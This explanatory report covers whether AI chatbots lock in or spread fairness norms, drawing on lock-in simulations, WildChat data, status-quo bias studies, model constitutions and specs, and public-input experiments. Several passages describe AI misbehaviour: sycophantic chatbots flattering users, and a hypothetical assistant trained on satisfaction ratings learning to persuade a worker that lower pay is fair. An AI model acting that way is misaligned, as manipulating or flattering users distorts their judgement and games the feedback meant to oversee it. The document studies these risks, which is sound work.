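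Lock-in can persist indefinitely in an extension of the model where a developer's fixed values also pull on the assistant's estimate. If this pull is as strong as the assistant's learning (both 0.1), and the environment moves away from the developer's values and then stops changing, the user settles halfway between the environment and the developer's values and stays there. This version is closer to current chatbots, which get most of their norms from shared training rather than from each user. The developer can change the fixed values by retraining, but retraining involves delays.

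### What the simulation assumes

The simulation assumes that the environment defines the best values, and of its assumptions this one fits fairness worst. In a society that accepted slavery, the simulation would score an opponent of slavery as poorly adapted and an assistant that helped them keep their views as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish useful changes from harmful ones such as the erosion of human rights, which an attachment to past values might protect people from.

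The paper proves that under steady drift, more AI influence always means more error. This main result also follows almost directly from the assumption that AI influence always pulls towards the user's past, since the assistants in the basic equations offer only an average of the user's earlier values. A real assistant might also tell its user about new arguments or about what other people now think, which would amount to a higher learning rate, w. If an assistant with the default influence also doubled w from 0.05 to 0.1, the lag would be 20 steps, the same as with no AI influence. The paper models the opposite case, in which the assistant filters what the user sees of the world and slows their learning.

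The basic version also treats the environment as independent of the population, whereas a norm of fairness consists largely of what people expect of one another. Another extension lets the environment follow average opinion, so that people who are slow to change also slow the norm:

speed of change = outside pressure / (1 + (k/w) × (1 + α/λ))

The new term, k, is how quickly institutions respond to public opinion. When k is 0.05, norms move at half the speed of the outside pressure if AI has no influence, and at a third of the pressure's speed if AI has its default influence. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". Their simulations leave out births and deaths, so they don't include generational change.

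One proposed assistant reduces its influence and learns faster when its user falls behind the environment. This works in simulation because the equations specify the environment's position. Doing this with a real assistant would require knowing which norms are now right, and developers have no agreed way to find that out.

### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied one model shared by many users. In their mathematical version, users estimate a number from their own noisy observations and from an AI that pools everyone's opinions. They treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their earlier opinion, so they count that opinion twice and become more confident in it. The AI then learns the more confident opinion and repeats it.

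Whether this runs out of control depends on how much the users and the AI trust each other, where a trust of 1 means treating another's opinion as being as reliable as one's own. If the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the AI, is more than 1, the group almost certainly becomes confident in a false answer. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 in both directions are enough. Qiu and colleagues note that trust may fall as a group grows, so a chatbot with millions of users won't necessarily pass the threshold.

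This mathematics applies only to questions with a true answer, which people can get wrong. There may be no true answer to how a couple should divide the housework, but people can still be wrong about what most others think about it, and that mistake could help keep an old norm in place.

To study opinions expressed in words, the researchers used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people held opinions on four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority combined everyone's opinions into one statement, and the people revised their own. Opinions on all four questions converged near one end of the scale. On one question, the average rose from about 0.5 to around 0.9 over 200 rounds.

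This is weak evidence about people. The starting opinions came from Reddit, but the same model wrote every revised opinion and all the authority's statements. An authority that only averaged the group's opinions would have left the group near 0.5, so some of the movement probably came from the model's leanings. The simulated people also received no new evidence and did not talk to one another.

The paper's evidence from real users comes from WildChat, the dataset that Bhatia and colleagues used for fine-tuning. It contains about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a website over a year. The researchers used software to extract 5.4 million concepts and arrange them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their diversity score is high when two concepts chosen at random tend to be far apart in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of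 concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

If models reinforce users' ideas and then learn from them again, diversity should turn downwards each time the site switches to a version trained on newer human data. It did at all three switches the researchers could test. A sudden turn is stronger evidence than a gradual decline because most other influences on what people write change gradually.

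The rest of the results are mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, which helps to rule out a change in who was using the site. All six measures of diversity fell after the switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

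Qiu and colleagues are not certain why the drops occurred. People might use a new version for the tasks it does better, and so write about fewer subjects. Its style could also narrow the follow-up questions people ask, even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. To establish a loop, researchers would have to show that the new version's views came from people the old version had influenced. They cannot show that with WildChat, and OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations.

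The score is also an imperfect measure of lock-in because it depends on which concepts people mention, not on the positions they take. A hundred people arguing about inheritance tax from every side would probably score lower than a hundred people with the same politics discussing a hundred subjects. Less diversity also doesn't necessarily mean slower change, since a population could converge quickly on a new norm. The researchers suggest randomised experiments, such as using a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers for some users.

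### Advice that favours existing policies

The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (October 2026) describes a study by Wynes, Shah and Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications* that tested chatbots' climate-related advice. The chatbots endorsed policies already in place 70% of the time but new ones only 34% of the time. If the advice depended only on a policy's merits, the two figures would be the same.

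ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a chatbot's answers to two prompts. In the first, a political staffer is considering a rule that would pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In the second, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, and the chatbot advises keeping it.

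The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind from four topics (equality, animal welfare, biodiversity and consumer freedoms), three types of user and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each policy once as new and once as existing, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

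The university's headline is broader than the study's results, which showed no strong sign of the bias in recipes or home heating. The chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they were in Norway than to users in Canada, but less often than people in either country were buying them. This lag is similar to the one in the Google DeepMind simulation, though it concerns purchases rather than approval of a norm.

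A preference for existing policies also differs from an attachment to old norms. If a manager asked whether to introduce equal hourly pay for part-time staff, a chatbot with this bias would be more likely to advise against it. Once the firm had adopted equal pay, the same chatbot would be more likely to advise keeping it. The bias would make a new norm slower to adopt and then slower to reverse, whichever norm was fairer. Some caution is reasonable because reversing a policy is disruptive and an existing policy has been tried, but these reasons seem unlikely to justify a gap of 36 percentage points.

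### Whether feedback training causes the bias

Human feedback could plausibly cause this bias. Raters may prefer cautious advice, and users may like to hear that a plan they have already started is sound. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports a study in *Science* in which chatbots were, on average, 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's existing point of view. Participants preferred the flattering models even when the advice was bad, so training on their choices would reward flattery.

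Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found a related bias towards inaction. In moral dilemmas, language models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than human participants. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. They compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably come from fine-tuning for use as chatbots.

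The tendency to answer "no" might explain part of the Waterloo result. A chatbot that answered no to introducing the wind turbine pause and no to repealing it would appear to favour the status quo, even if its answers did not depend on which policy was in place. The study used two phrasings, which may have reduced this problem.

Other evidence points to pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction sets and on each other's. They repeated this with three random seeds and measured 32 biases, including status quo bias. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data.

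The two findings are compatible. Both pretrained models scored close to zero on one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Fine-tuning may therefore bring out a bias whose direction depends largely on pretraining. But Itzhak and colleagues trained on instructions with example answers, not on preference comparisons, and the chatbot fine-tuning that Cheung and colleagues examined can include both, so neither study isolates the effect of human feedback. Researchers could isolate it by giving the Waterloo prompts to copies of one open model saved after each stage of training, as Bhatia and colleagues did with questions about immigration and abortion.

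### Which moment's preferences count

If a model can change what people want, their wants no longer specify what it should do. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether an AI system should act in the interest of our current, past or future selves. This question doesn't arise in standard reinforcement learning, which uses a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead use a family of reward functions, one for each set of preferences a person might have. The same event can score well under one function and badly under another, and the AI's actions can affect which one applies.

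Suppose a part-time worker thinks she deserves the same hourly pay as her full-time colleagues and asks an assistant for help. If it helps her negotiate, she has a 10% chance of success. If it gradually persuades her that lower pay is fair, she will be content with her current pay. If satisfaction counts as 1 and dissatisfaction as 0, helping her negotiate scores 0.1 on average by her original preferences, and persuading her scores 0. But persuading her scores 1 by the preferences she ends up with. An assistant trained on how satisfied she says she is at the end would therefore learn to persuade her.

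Judging everything by her original preferences would prevent this, but it would also penalise an assistant that gave her employer a good argument for equal pay, even if he was later glad to have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. They found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful, and concluded that there may be no straightforward solution.

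Keeping the model up to date does not solve the problem either. *Static vs Dynamic Alignment* contrasts a model that follows what someone wanted when it was trained with one that follows what they want now, and argues that the second is preferable but less likely to result from training. In the worker's case, an assistant that followed her present wishes would endorse whatever it had already persuaded her to accept.

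In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) shift attention from choosing a set of preferences to governing how AI changes them. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, which can conflict within one person. In their view, an AI system may influence people's values if the changes are coherent, based on good evidence, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection by the people affected. They point out that schools deliberately teach fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns try to change what people want.

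This gives a reason to object to the assistant in the example, since the worker might well reject her new view if she learned how she came to hold it. It is less helpful when the influence is slow and open. A persuasive enough model could also produce the endorsement that is supposed to justify its influence.

### The case that models spread new norms

Models may also speed up changes in norms. Zhang and colleagues found that most models' answers in English are more secular and self-expressive than many people's own values. For someone in a conservative community, a chatbot may be the first source to defend an unfamiliar view of marriage or women's work. It would then pull that person away from their past views, contrary to the assumption in the Google DeepMind simulation.

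Models can also prompt people to reflect. The conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs show that an AI can change firmly held views. A chatbot that sets out several positions could show users arguments their friends would never make. Wynes advises people to ask explicitly for the case for doing something new. The rising diversity in WildChat's GPT-3.5 messages fits this more hopeful account, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have been learning to use a versatile tool better.

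These possibilities depend on how people use the models. Someone who asks for the case against their own view will probably get a good one, but the findings on flattery suggest that someone who asks whether they were right to leave their sister out of a will is more likely to hear that they were. The same model could therefore spread a new norm among people who are curious about it while strengthening the old norm among the rest.

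Spreading new norms, where models do so, is different from tracking them. If chatbots moved people in many countries towards the same answers, polls would eventually record those answers as public opinion. A developer comparing its chatbot with the polls would find close agreement, and could easily conclude that the chatbot had followed a change it had helped cause.

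## Written principles and public input

A developer can write down a norm of fairness and train the model on the text, rather than relying on raters or polls to supply the norm. Developers in several countries now publish such documents, usually called constitutions or model specifications. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance on writing them and lists eight open problems. These documents have replaced some of the raters' judgments in training, so the people who write them now have some of the influence that raters had.

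### From a text to a training signal

In 2021, in an early project called PALMS, Solaiman and Dennison wrote short positions on several sensitive topics, including injustice and inequality, and used those positions to write 80 answers to questions. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on these answers made its writing less toxic and closer to the positions, and the effects were larger in larger models. The positions drew on human rights law and Western movements for equality, so the few pages this small group wrote contained a fairly specific set of norms.

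Anthropic's constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), uses a model for most of the writing and grading. In the first stage, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list, and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces two answers to each prompt, and a grading model picks one according to another randomly drawn principle. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF. In the original experiments, people still compared answers for helpfulness, while the principles were used for harmlessness.

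Suppose a manager asks for a pay policy, and the principle is to choose the response that treats people doing the same work alike. One draft gives part-time staff the same hourly rate as full-time staff and the other doesn't. If the grader gives the first draft a probability of 90%, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the gap between the two drafts' scores at ln(90/10), or about 2.2. If human raters split 60 to 40, the gap would be only 0.41. A grader that applies a written principle consistently can therefore remove the disagreement that a group of people would have recorded.

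Bai and colleagues had to limit this effect. When the grader reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and training worked better when the researchers kept them between 40% and 60%. At 60% the gap is again 0.41. How strongly a principle counted therefore depended on a limit the researchers chose to make training work well.

The makeup of the list also affects how much weight each idea gets. If a developer picks one of 50 principles at random for each comparison, each principle is used in about 2% of comparisons, so an idea that appears in several principles is applied several times as often. The word "harmless" appears six times in the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023.

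Written principles don't replace raters entirely, because the grader has to interpret them. A principle such as "choose the fairest answer" doesn't specify whether a bonus should go mainly to the lowest paid or be the same for everyone. The grader decides based on whatever it learned from pretraining and from earlier raters.

### Anthropic's constitution

The 2023 constitution was a list of instructions to the grader. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes it as drawing on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, industry content-safety practices and principles from other organisations.

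In January 2026 Anthropic published a very different document, a long essay addressed to its model, Claude, that explains the reasons for most of its instructions. Claude should weigh fairness alongside many other values. On contested political questions, it should by default give balanced information and withhold its own opinions. Anthropic also wants Claude to keep to conventional behaviour and to basic values that most people share, even when its own reasoning leads to a different conclusion.

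The same essay expresses the hope that the mistakes of Claude's own time and place will not limit its ethics. This is hard to reconcile with conventional behaviour while a norm is changing, because the conventional view may be the mistake. Anthropic addresses this by letting Claude argue for a view it considers better, but not act on that view alone. In the case of part-time pay, Claude could tell the manager that unequal rates are unfair, but it should not slip an equal rate into a policy the manager asked it to write differently.

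### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from many departments approves each update. OpenAI writes the document mainly for people to read and debate. Each rule in it has a level of authority. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm and the law, but they can change the defaults.

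The October 2025 version had a hard rule on fairness. It asked the model to consider "relevant context", ignore irrelevant details, and not favour anyone because of demographic traits unless the law or the situation required it (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem twice, once under the name Mike and once under Maria, and the model should give both the same mark. In another, a user wants an advertisement for a flatmate in Brooklyn, and the model should leave out "no white people" but may include "no parents". Many people outside the company might draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable exclusions differently.

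That version also divided moral questions into settled and open ones. The model was generally to describe laws, social norms and cultural views on euthanasia without taking a side, but to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. The rule included no test for when a question moves from one group to the other. For example, American support for same-sex marriage passed 50% and kept rising for years before it slipped, and OpenAI would have had to decide when, if ever, to treat the question as settled.

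On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The revision is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision added a default on following relevant social norms, and that care includes "following relevant social and professional norms".

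In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* had already listed respect for social norms and applicable law, but as part of an objective called "Reflect well on OpenAI". The reason for respecting norms has since changed from the company's reputation to treating people well. The practical difference may be small, but the newer reason applies even when nobody outside the conversation would see the answer.

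In the revision, OpenAI also warns against letting a model decide for itself what a person truly wants or "what future society should choose", because this replaces people's judgement with its own (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help the user reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually conclude as a decision the user has already made.

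A model might predict, perhaps correctly, that people in 2050 will consider today's treatment of part-time staff unjust. Under the new text, it could mention the argument but should not write pay policies to fit the norms it predicts for 2050. Qiu and colleagues tested projections of this kind in experiments with historical text, but they chose the projection themselves and could inspect it.

Mowshowitz found the new version similar in substance to the old one and still built on rules, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasizes character. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so readers learn little from them about hard cases. Hard cases are most of what a reader needs on contested norms, since nearly everyone already agrees about Mike and Maria.

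### Stating a norm and referring to one

OpenAI's new default refers to norms without listing them. Such wording can stay in place for decades, whereas someone would have to rewrite a principle stating that part-time staff should earn the full-time hourly rate if opinion changed. Legislators use the same approach when they require "reasonable" care.

The model then has to identify the current norm and who holds it. Its pretraining text comes from many periods, and a web search may turn up the loudest view and miss the most common one. If a manager in Manila uses an American company's software to write a policy for staff in Dhaka, the norms of at least three countries could be relevant. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revised Model Spec leaves more of a model's writing style to context, language and culture. Tone is easier to adapt this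 way than pay, because a firm can write to each office in that office's style but may want one pay rule for all of them.

A reference to social norms also gives no guidance where people are divided. When 65% of a country holds one view and about a third holds another, there may be no norm to follow. The defaults on objectivity, which OpenAI kept, are probably a better guide in such cases.

### Revising a text or collecting new ratings

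Written principles have a large practical advantage when a norm changes. In the earlier example, 100,000 old comparisons about part-time pay outweighed 20,000 new ones. A developer who revised the principle could have a model grade all 120,000 pairs again under the new text. At less than a cent per comparison, this would cost under $1,200, while human raters would cost at least $120,000. The new labels would not depend on when the developer collected the pairs, so the old majority would disappear from the training data. The two answers in each pair would still have to differ on the question, but a developer can have a model write answers that do.

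Changes to a text are also easier to see. Mowshowitz published a line-by-line comparison of the two versions of the Spec five days after the revision. Nobody outside a company can do that with its preference comparisons. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also states that developers and researchers may freely adapt the document, so a developer with different views on fairness can start from it and change the parts they reject.

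Ratings have an advantage over written principles because new comparisons record shifts in raters' opinions even if nobody at the company has noticed them, provided the guidelines let raters express them. Written principles stay the same until someone decides to change them. OpenAI says it usually updates its text in response to public feedback, problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. It doesn't list changes in public opinion separately, so the company would presumably learn of them through complaints. People who complain to an AI company about part-time pay are unlikely to be a representative sample, and a norm can change considerably before anyone complains.

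### Whether behaviour follows the text

Revising the written principles does not affect a model's behaviour until training changes the model. OpenAI aims to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of its current models, and it gives several reasons why models fall short of the text. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and training cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that when the October 2026 revision came out, the company conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text.

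The flattering version of GPT-4o is a clear case of a gap between written rules and behaviour. The Spec already prohibited flattery when OpenAI released that model. *SpecEval* (2025) points this out in arguing more generally that significant gaps remain. The thumbs-up ratings and the other changes in that update evidently affected the model more than the written rule did.

In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied which kinds of training make a model follow its principles in unfamiliar situations. They measured older Claude models' misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution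 and stories of AI systems behaving well also helped.

If the finding extends to fairness, a developer that wants a model to adopt a new norm should train it on both examples and the reasons for the norm. A model trained only on examples of fair pay policies for part-time staff might write such policies well but still assign part-time staff worse shifts. But the experiments concerned conduct that hardly anyone defends. When people disagree about a norm, they also disagree about the reasons for it, and a model that had learned those reasons thoroughly might apply one side's view in many situations its developer never intended.

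Training could also change behaviour only in situations similar to its examples, as it did when the researchers trained directly on cases like the test. So even if a developer can edit a written principle quickly, users may not see a difference soon.

### A constitution written by the public

If a model can learn norms from a text, people who don't work for its developer can write that text. Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project, tested this by training one model on principles from the public and another on Anthropic's own.

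They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because early trials without that filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants could choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before writing one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals they judged unsuitable, which left 275 statements. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal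 activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

To choose among the rest, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern. They estimated the share of each group that would agree with a statement and multiplied the two shares. If 90% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.81. If one group contains 90% of participants, a statement supported by 98% of that group and 60% of the smaller one scores 0.59, although about 94% of all participants agree with it.

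Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cutoff score at 0.723. They matched the number mainly so that the training method would work without changes. The number of public ideas included therefore depended on how many ideas the company's document contained.

Multiplying the shares protects small groups from large ones, but it also removes statements the groups disagree on. One of the starting statements was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. A principle like that is kept only if large shares of both groups support it. The median statement scored 0.70, which fits the researchers' conclusion that people mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave. But people who agree that a chatbot should be unbiased can still disagree about whether equal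 pay for part-time staff is fair.

The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained a model on each constitution, using the same data, settings and random seed so that only the constitution differed. This is one of the better-controlled comparisons in the field, although each model was trained only once.

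| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the better reply. The ratings are on the Elo scale used in chess, with an older Anthropic model set at zero. A gap of 22 points means one model would be preferred about 53% of the time. That gap was only just statistically significant, and the paper is inconsistent about what it measures. The results table labels the scale harmfulness, but the text at one point calls the gap a difference in helpfulness.

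The models differed most clearly in bias. On BBQ, the set of questions about stereotypes that Ganguli and colleagues also used, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, and its improvement on disability was comparatively large. Huang and colleagues think the public's principle on accessibility may explain that. Greater caution could explain some of the rest. The public model declined more often to give opinions on political questions, and the right answer to an ambiguous BBQ question is that there isn't enough information.

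Because of that habit, the public model matched the opinions of every political group slightly less well than the company's model did, by two to three percentage points, on the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Both models remained closer to liberals than to conservatives. The participants were a representative sample of Americans, but they had voted on how a chatbot should behave, and many of them wanted one that didn't take sides. The public model was more direct on questions with a factual answer. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the company's model declined to answer.

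The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. Their participants all came from one country and voted at one time. Until someone runs the vote again, the resulting constitution is as fixed as one written by employees.

### OpenAI's survey on its Spec

OpenAI instead started from its own text and looked for disagreements with it. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. They all had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

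Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four answers per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, explained the rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to reflect different realistic opinions, which avoids the problem Zhang and colleagues found with sets of answers that all lean the same way. The model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec.

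People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. People disagreed with the rankings mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret as support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the text. The model might have agreed with people nearly as often without the Spec, and testing it that way would make the figure more informative. The Spec's wording can also be read in several ways, so another model could have produced a different figure. Even so, two InstructGPT raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so 80% is not low for answers chosen to divide people.

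The company turned disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a person can't read the responses of a million people.

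OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and set some aside on grounds of principle or practicality. It was less willing to change rules with high authority. The Spec of October 2025 includes an example in which the model agrees to write a paragraph against "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people. This may be one result of the process, since criticism of pseudoscience had been an area of disagreement. The two proposals OpenAI held back concerned political messages tailored to particular audiences and erotica for adults. Participants had judged single answers, whereas the reviewers also considered what would happen if anyone could mass-produce persuasive messages.

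That is a fair reason for caution, but it also shows that employees decided what to do with the evidence participants supplied. OpenAI didn't check with participants that the final wording matched what they had meant, and it noted that such a heavily automated process might not seem legitimate. It also listed the small sample, the choice of prompts and the English requirement as limits. The English requirement matters for norms of fairness because people who read English in Kenya or Japan are probably younger, more educated and more exposed to American views than their neighbours.

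In an earlier programme, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Several teams found that public views changed often, even from one day to the next, which a single survey can't capture. OpenAI concluded that such a process has to reach people's more stable values and be repeated often enough to catch real changes.

Day-to-day changes in people's judgments are unlikely to be changes in a norm. They look more like the inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues found when people judged the same patients repeatedly. A developer could run a yearly poll on each contested rule in its written principles, which would separate such variation from a lasting trend.

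### Governments as authors

The law sets some norms for developers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers. It allows suppliers to meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts and specifications, which gives companies another reason to put their models' principles in writing.

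The order governs only what agencies buy. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. A company could in principle supply a separate version to the government, but maintaining two sets of norms is expensive, so the order's conditions may well affect the version the public uses.

People disagree about what neutrality requires, and a different president could define it differently. An official applying the order could reasonably object to the model that Ganguli and colleagues trained longest, which favoured Black students even when told to ignore race. But the order treats one view of how to correct past discrimination as ideology, while supporters of that view would call such correction necessary for fairness.

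China's interim rules on generative AI prescribe which values a service must respect, whereas the American order calls for suppliers to keep a particular ideology out. The Chinese rules have been in force since August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes equality and justice, and prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation and health.

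Neither text settles what to tell the manager about part-time pay. A Chinese provider might find an argument for equal rates in the official value of equality, and an American supplier could present both sides and count as neutral. But developers can track a legal rule more easily than public opinion, because the rule is written down and changes on a known date. The company also has to respond to the change even if most of the public still holds the old view.

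## Whose norms should count

A law, a company's guideline and a poll can disagree about what is fair, and a developer has to decide which one its model should follow. Developers can measure what each choice would involve, but they can't settle the question by measurement alone. The answer depends partly on why they use raters, which they seldom explain.

### Three accounts of what raters do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters' judgements can play. On the extension account, raters apply the developer's judgement to cases that the developer has no time to decide. On the evidence account, they supply information about facts or about what a community believes. On the authority account, their choices give the developer a reason to act because the raters represent a population, whether or not those choices are correct.

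Suppose an employer asks an assistant to help design a tie-break rule that gives the job to the applicant from a disadvantaged ethnic group when two applicants score equally. The developer has to decide whether the assistant should help, and its 100 raters split 58 to 42. The table applies Coyne's distinctions to this case.

| Account | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What the split means | What counts as an error |
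|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer fits our policy? | Some raters misread the policy, or it is unclear | A departure from the developer's view |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge, such as employment lawyers | Is this rule lawful here? | Some raters are mistaken | A false answer |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample | Would people here think this rule fair? | Opinion is divided, roughly 58 to 42 | A wrong estimate of opinion |
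| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the assistant help with this rule? | The minority lost a vote | An unfair procedure, or a developer that ignores the result |

Training on the majority's choice suits some of these purposes and defeats others. For facts, the usual justification is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 raters independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, perhaps because they share a misconception, the majority is wrong about 84% of the time. For opinion, keeping only the majority's choice discards the fact that 42% disagreed, which is what the developer wanted to know. Removing raters who disagree with the developer is sensible on the extension account but would bias a sample meant to represent the public.

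Developers often mix these roles. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could identify speech sensitive for particular groups, which treats raters as independent sources of evidence. Instructions to prefer "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers leave raters unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters agree so little.

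Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into parts and collecting each separately. For the tie-break rule, lawyers could say whether it is legal, researchers could estimate its effect on who gets hired, and a poll could measure whether people think it fair. That leaves open whether the assistant should help when the rule is legal and people disagree about it. Coyne thinks no independent standard settles such questions, so only extension or authority is appropriate. Someone who believes there are moral facts about hiring would object that raters could still supply evidence about them, though identifying the expert raters would be hard.

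### Developers who decide and answer for it

The main argument for letting the developer decide is accountability. If a company chooses the norms, people know whom to blame when its assistant helps an employer discriminate. Coyne points out that both other accounts give a company some grounds for not interfering with its raters, which spreads the responsibility. A company also has a reputation to protect and perhaps an interest in controlling its own speech. Those interests seem decisive for matters of style, such as whether an assistant sounds excited. They matter much less for the tie-break rule, which affects applicants who may never have used the company's product.

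Being answerable for a decision is also different from being entitled to make it. A surgeon answers for an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. And a company is answerable only if outsiders can see what it did. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF makes this harder to see, because companies leave the criteria vague, seldom say who the raters were and keep changing their models.

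Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue more broadly that RLHF cannot produce a model with shared human values, because no set of values is both universal and detailed enough to train on. Raters have an incentive to guess what their employers, who are mostly American or at least Western, want to hear. Even sincere raters are not representative, because they have the equipment and skills for the work and often need to accept precarious jobs. Values also change at different rates in different places, so someone has to judge which changes justify retraining and how large a change has to be. In the researchers' view, the norms of powerful groups will probably spread to everyone else as a result, without anyone being forced to accept them. They want democratic institutions, law and policy to settle questions of value, and they prefer smaller models built for limited purposes.

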